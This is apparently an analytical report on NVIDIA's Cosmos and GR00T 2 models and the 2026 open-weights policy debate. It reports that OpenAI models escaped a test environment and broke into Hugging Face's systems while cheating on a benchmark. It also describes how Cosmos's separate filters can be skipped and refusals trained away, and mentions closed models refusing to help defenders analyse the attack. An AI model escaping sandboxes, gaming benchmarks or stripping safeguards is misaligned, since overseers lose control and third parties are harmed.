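For the physics test, the team used a physics engine to render 800 videos of falling objects, dominoes, seesaws, spinning tops and similar scenes. Each model received the first frame or the first nine frames and predicted the rest. The score is the area where the predicted and true objects overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and two equal squares offset sideways by a quarter of their width score 0.6.

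| Model | Camera path recovered | Overlap, 1 frame given | Overlap, 9 frames given |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLDM | 4.4% | – | – |
| Cosmos 4B, autoregressive | 35.6% | 0.394 | 0.481 |
| Cosmos 12B, autoregressive | – | 0.395 | 0.487 |
| Cosmos 7B, diffusion (continuing a video) | 68.4% | 0.332 | 0.592 |
| Cosmos 14B, diffusion (continuing a video) | – | 0.338 | 0.598 |
| Real video | 56.4% | – | – |

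The 7-billion-parameter diffusion model scored better than real video on the camera test. Real rooms already have correct geometry, so the test probably rewards clean, simple footage as well as correct geometry. It also does not assess moving objects.

The physics results are weaker. Starting from nine frames helps because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Some of the gain in overlap may be an artefact, since NVIDIA says it left the given frames out of its pixel scores but doesn't say so for overlap. Doubling or tripling the model's size made almost no difference. Larger models made better-looking videos, but objects still vanished, changed shape or defied gravity. In a separate check of 100 inputs, the smallest autoregressive model made objects pop up from below in 15% of videos when it started from one frame, compared with 2% for the 12-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA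 concluded that current models "fall short as reliable simulators of the physical world". This is a serious problem for testing robots, because a policy could pass by exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

### From Cosmos 2.5 to Cosmos 3.5

*World Simulation With Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* describes NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict 2.5, a 2025 model that combines three earlier ones and generates up to 30 seconds of video. A companion model, Transfer 2.5, turns simple simulated scenes into realistic footage.

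Cosmos 3 was released in June 2026. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), it handles language, images, video, audio and actions in a single model, where developers previously had to combine several. It also combines the two approaches that the first Cosmos kept separate, using an autoregressive part for reasoning and a diffusion part for generation. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that the training data grew to 20 trillion tokens, including 400 million real and synthetic videos. The data also included records of human and robot actions, so the model learned about movement from the start and not only in later fine-tuning.

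A smaller version, Cosmos 3 Edge, followed in July (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push*, 2026). Briski (2026) introduced Cosmos 3.5 in October in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. The announcement includes no scores and is mostly about tools: cheaper post-training, software for preparing data, and versions of the model for trying out driving and robot handling interactively before real-world tests.

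NVIDIA reports that Cosmos 3 ranks first among open models on several public leaderboards, including Physics-IQ, which tests physical realism, and RoboLab, which tests robotics. On VANTAGE-Bench, which tests understanding of footage from fixed cameras, its lead is only over models of similar size. These rankings show that Cosmos 3 is competitive, but they don't measure how often objects in its scenes still behave as if there were no gravity, which a developer would need to know before relying on it for testing.

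### GR00T 2, a robot model built on Cosmos

The clearest use of Cosmos so far is as the starting point for a policy, a model that controls robots. NVIDIA presented one such model, GR00T 2, at a robotics conference on 9 November (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*) and describes it as built on Cosmos.

Most earlier robot models of this kind take camera images and an instruction and predict only the robot's movements. GR00T 2 predicts the movements and the future video together. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, explains that this helps because ordinary video of people at work contains no motor commands but does show what happens when a hand pushes a part into a slot. NVIDIA could therefore train on 403,000 hours of first-person human video, alongside 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots and 10,000 hours of people using handheld grippers. As the team added human video, average progress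 on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

On 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations and 95% of the time after five demonstrations per task, which amount to less than three minutes of data. In a chemistry task, a robot learned to line a funnel with filter paper and wet it, and succeeded 65% of the time. It learned the task from human demonstrations alone, though it still needed some general movement data for its own body. These are NVIDIA's figures, but they come from real robots, so they are better evidence of usefulness than any of the 2025 video scores.

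General-purpose models are now competitors. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120 but needed 18.56 seconds per decision. The fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds, roughly 1/150 as long, and that difference matters more than a few points of accuracy when a robot has to catch a slipping cup.

NVIDIA planned to release the weights and code in December 2026. In mid-November it had not yet named a licence, according to Maldonado's *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (2026).

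### Guardrails and licence

The first Cosmos came with filters for both prompts and generated videos, described in the 2025 paper. A blocklist rejects prompts that contain certain words or their grammatical variants, and a language model called Aegis then checks for subtler requests for violence, sexual content, weapons and other harms. Once a video is generated, a classifier examines each frame and rejects the whole video if any frame fails. Another program pixelates every detected face larger than 20 × 20 pixels. NVIDIA's testers produced and graded more than 10,000 videos from prompts designed to find weaknesses, but the paper doesn't report how many harmful videos passed the filters.

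Anyone who has the weights can technically skip these filters by loading the model in their own code, without retraining it. The filters are separate programs, and the paper describes no refusal training inside the video models. Without the filters, faces would come out unblurred. The filters mainly keep developers who leave them on from producing something harmful by accident. They check content and don't assess whether the physics is accurate.

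The remaining barrier is legal. NVIDIA released the first Cosmos models under its Open Model License, which also covered earlier Nemotrons, and its page on Cosmos 2.5 lists the same licence. Under the licence's guardrail clause, a user who switched off the filters without replacing them would lose their rights. NVIDIA is unlikely to notice a breach on somebody else's computer unless the results become public.

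NVIDIA released the first models, their tokenizers and small test sets, but not the 20 million hours of video. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA lists datasets among the open parts, while the paper *Cosmos 3* mentions code, trained models and benchmarks. More training video is available for GR00T 2. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of first-person footage, about a quarter as much as the human video used to train the model, according to 易.

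### The dispute over scraped video

A leak revealed some of the video's origins. In August 2024, five months before the launch, 404 Media published *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, based on internal emails and chat messages about a project called Cosmos. A former employee told the news site that NVIDIA had asked staff to download videos from YouTube, Netflix and elsewhere. When employees raised legal concerns about using YouTube videos and datasets that academics had compiled for research, managers replied that the highest levels of the company had approved their use.

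The headline claim of "a human lifetime" of video per day comes from a May email by Ming-Yu Liu, a project leader, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia reportedly caught scraping AI data from Netflix and YouTube (again)*. TechSpot puts the rate at 80 years of video a day, which would be about 700,000 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accused of scraping 'A Human Lifetime' of videos per day* counts only the waking hours of a 73-year life and gets 426,320 hours. According to a summary by Willison (2024), staff downloaded the videos with a free tool, yt-dlp, through a changing set of Amazon internet addresses. By the time of the email they had compiled 38.5 million hours, Notebookcheck reports, almost twice the raw total in the 2025 paper.

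NVIDIA defended the practice, telling 404 Media that it was complying with "the letter and the spirit of copyright law". The 2025 paper credits Liu as the platform's architect, so the released models very likely came from the same project. But the paper doesn't name the websites its internet video came from, and outsiders can't tell which downloads ended up in the training set.

Soon after the leak, YouTube creator David Millette filed a class action against NVIDIA, arguing that it had profited from his and other creators' videos without their permission. His case, as 404 Media described it, relied on unjust enrichment and California's Unfair Competition Law rather than copyright infringement, which the novelists suing over books allege.

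## NVIDIA's public case for open weights and the replies to it

NVIDIA defended open models in Washington before it had a strong one of its own. In September 2023 its chief scientist, William Dally, told a Senate subcommittee that many AI models were already open-source and that anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. He argued that no single country or company could control the technology. NVIDIA made a much fuller case in an open letter in July 2026, and the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied in detail.

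### The letter of 24 July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Shares in NVIDIA and other chip companies fell because investors feared that cheaper, more efficient models would need fewer chips. In Washington, officials debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training it on an American model's outputs.

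On 24 July Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, shared NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and NVIDIA's rivals AMD and Intel, according to Microsoft's page for the letter. Anthropic declined to sign. The signatories gave up little, since the letter doesn't commit them to anything.

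As Fortune (2026) noted, the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. It asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They do concede the main difficulty, that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

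Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse a model.

### Access, competition and distillation

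The letter's first economic argument is that open weights reduce costs, because a start-up or hospital can build on a downloaded model without training one itself or paying a leading lab's prices for every task. The letter also says that many companies can host and adapt the same weights, so they compete with each other as well as with the model developers. Customers who hold the weights can keep their data in-house and don't lose their work if a supplier raises prices or withdraws a model.

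Amodei accepted all of this, though he qualified the claim that open weights strengthen competition with "at least for some use cases". The qualification is fair, because Nemotron 3 Ultra needs an eight-chip server even when compressed, so small organisations will usually rent it from a hosting company and have to trust that company with their data. They can still change hosts without changing models.

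The two sides are also fairly close on distillation. The letter defends it as a common technique and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying of closed models. Amodei agreed with that approach but is more worried about distillation, which takes much less computing than training from scratch and so lets Chinese labs build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. He wants the government to deter companies from distilling models on an industrial scale.

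Huang told Axios that learning from other AI is "fundamental to intelligence", though he agreed that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts. The interview, Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, came hours after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over stolen American technology. NVIDIA has a stake in this dispute because it trained Ultra on millions of answers from other developers' models. Those developers had published their weights, so this is not comparable to the copying that Kratsios alleges. A broad restriction on distillation could cover both practices, which is a good argument for a targeted restriction.

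### Whether openness helps defenders

The serious disagreement is about security. According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. On 27 July NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

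An incident that month gave the argument some support. As Axios reported, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. They refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. Closed developers can evidently lose control of their models too, and refusals can hinder defenders. But a closed developer could also fix the refusals by giving only vetted defenders a version that refuses less.

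Amodei disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, but the defence would take years even if everything went well.

Whether giving attackers and defenders the same tool favours defence probably depends on the field. It may well do so in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it and send the fix to every user within days. In biology, learning that someone could make a virus more dangerous does not give defenders a vaccine. The letter discusses cybersecurity but does not mention biology.

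Huang also argues that withholding one model achieves little when others are available. He told Axios that Anthropic should offer its restricted cyber model, Claude Mythos, to everyone, since open models "are available anyhow". This argument holds only if the open models are about as capable as Mythos.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model reliably does what its developers intend). The results would then settle whether open models carry more risk. Tests of an open model would have to include versions retrained not to refuse requests, because somebody will make one. The proposal's weak point is enforcement abroad. Amodei says that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, but Moonshot can publish weights from Beijing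 whatever American law requires.

### The comparison with open-source software

The letter relies heavily on the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and which outsiders can inspect and repair. Programmers write source code for other people to read, so a reviewer can find a faulty line, explain the error and propose a correction. But nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Researchers who have the weights still learn about the model mostly by experiment, though they can test it as much as they like, measure its internal activity and retrain it, which is far more than most closed developers allow.

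In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike, later one of the letter's first signatories, downloaded the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on its own computer. R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects that the Chinese government probably considers sensitive, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Open weights let CrowdStrike run this test without DeepSeek's help, but the firm could not work out why R1 did this. The finding also weakens Huang's assurance that companies can use Chinese models safely inside "sandboxes", because a sandbox can stop a model from sending data to Beijing but can't stop a programmer from copying the model's flawed code into a product.

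The comparison with open-source software is weakest on repairs. When volunteers fix a flaw in open-source software, users install the update because the flaw puts them at risk. The same reasoning applies to flaws in an open model that hurt its user, such as insecure code, but not to abilities that the user turns against other people. The developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants help with an attack has every reason to keep the old one. The developer of a closed model can change it for all users at once and close an abuser's account.

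### What NVIDIA stands to gain

NVIDIA openly acknowledges its commercial interest in open models. "Free AI should be great for chips," Huang told Axios, and NVIDIA (2026) told shareholders in its annual report that demand for AI infrastructure grows as developers build on open models. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president who helps lead the Nemotron project, called the work a "business decision" rather than charity in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. One reason is that training Nemotron teaches NVIDIA what its future chips need to do well, such as which number formats to support. NVIDIA can't learn all of this from its customers, who spend a lot to find it out and keep the results secret. The other reason is that NVIDIA can sell more whenever AI grows, whoever is building it.

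Open models could also make NVIDIA less dependent on its largest customers. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, about half of its data-centre revenue came from the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies.

Huang's prediction about chips holds only if a more efficient model leads to enough additional use and customers run it on NVIDIA's chips. If a new model halves the computing needed per task, the number of tasks has to more than double before total demand for computing rises. In its filing for that quarter, NVIDIA warned investors that open-source AI "could reduce demand for our products and services" if people deploy it on competitors' platforms.

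It is unclear how much NVIDIA spends on open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that a regulatory filing showed a plan to spend $26 billion on them over five years, and that executives had confirmed this to WIRED. NVIDIA's filing for the quarter to October 2025 lists $26 billion for rented cloud computing, with payments spread over roughly the next five years. The company expected to use it for research and development and for its own cloud business, DGX Cloud. The filing's note on these commitments doesn't mention open models. If this is where the figure came from, only part of it would pay for open models, and NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how much. By August 2026 the cloud commitments had grown to $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*.

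A commercial motive doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong. Anthropic has one too, since free models compete with what it sells, and that doesn't make Amodei's concern about pandemics wrong either. A motive is a reason to check a party's claims and look for what it leaves out, which in the letter's case is biology. The business interests are also mixed. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, and NVIDIA agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so NVIDIA stands to profit from closed models as well.

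### The complaint about DeepSeek

The House committee's letter was mainly a complaint about NVIDIA. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, sent it to the Commerce Department on 28 January 2026, after obtaining company documents. He wrote that NVIDIA staff had undermined the export controls by helping DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s, less powerful chips made for the Chinese market. As evidence, he cited an internal NVIDIA report that DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU hours, a figure DeepSeek had itself published. NVIDIA had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model for its own business customers. Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planners have since reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models.

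In the documents, NVIDIA said its purpose was to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its products. In reply to the complaint, it said that China's military has more than enough domestic chips and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. This doesn't address the engineering help. A better defence is that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time and there was no public indication that it was a military contractor, both of which Moolenaar acknowledges in his own letter.

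The complaint is also a weak argument against open weights as such. Moolenaar points out that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state intelligence, so the army could probably have used DeepSeek's models even if the weights had stayed secret. Amodei similarly warns that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one that its developer trains in secret and gives only to the military and security services.

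### How NVIDIA assesses its own models

NVIDIA joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023 and later the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies launched in Seoul in 2024. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe the company's procedure for assessing risk and state that NVIDIA is not developing frontier models. They define these as general-purpose models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence. Under this definition, a model that only equalled the best existing model would not count, and Ultra is well short of equalling it.

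Each model gets a score from 1 to 5, which is the highest of its scores for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. At level 5, which includes agents that act without the user's approval, an independent committee such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee must approve the detailed assessment. At level 4, the head of the business unit can approve it, and at lower levels the engineering teams document their own results.

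The detailed assessment then rates individual hazards:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and the other terms from 0.5 to 2. Higher numbers are worse, and the maximum score is 64. The formula does not measure how many people would be harmed. A very unlikely disaster that is permanent, sudden, hidden and random scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. A frequent fault that is permanent and sudden but localised and easy to detect also scores 16, from 4 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 0.5). An engineered pandemic could therefore score the same as a recurring minor error. For frontier models, Simkin and colleagues add stress tests against extreme scenarios and list biological weapons among the hazards, but they say NVIDIA has no frontier models.

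They acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk of a model that people can download. In their worked example, the risk from disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after the team blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and watermarks the output. NVIDIA can enforce the first two measures on its own servers, but not when people run the model on their own computers.

More recent work is for companies that use open models. In October 2026 NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for them. Scovetta's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026) describes it as a shared list of risks with evaluations and controls. The guidance comes with Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and tools that NVIDIA promoted in its announcements of 1 December. IT之家's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026) reports that Cisco contributed tools for code security, privacy and tracing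 a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is developing monitors that look for harmful intent in a model's internal activity.

The data company Scale AI built tests for risks that no public test covered. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains that each test pairs a request the model should refuse with a similar one it should complete, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. For example, the model should summarize public reporting on a chemical plant accident for an analyst, but refuse to explain how to cause one, even if the analyst says it is for a training exercise. Scale AI also trained Nemotron further to make it safer in four risk areas. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports that this took little computing and that the models kept their general abilities.

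This is useful to a company that wants a safe model, but it does not constrain somebody who wants a dangerous one. If a little training can add refusals, a little more can probably remove them. NVIDIA says on its website that open models can be safe when teams evaluate the full system and apply controls, which is reasonable advice for customers but won't be followed by attackers.

### American policy in late 2026

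NVIDIA has got much of what it asked for. In November, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026). Over the summer, the administration told leading developers that it would not put such models through its voluntary safety tests. This exemption is nearly the opposite of Amodei's proposal and hard to justify on safety grounds, since developers can't recall open-weight models after release. Some in Congress doubt that restrictions would work. After meeting Huang in July, Democratic Senator Mark Warner said he was "not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle", The Straits Times reported.

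Chinese models get less support. The administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of them. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models and to give American developers of open models more computing power. Neither idea had become policy by late November. Huang has said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models.

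On 3 December Huang made a milder case to the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) spent much more time on chip exports than on open models, which he called important to America's "freedom to innovate". He said open models "can help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety and security". In July he had told reporters that American industry *needs* open weights for safety. The December claim is easier to defend and is compatible with testing the most capable open models before release.
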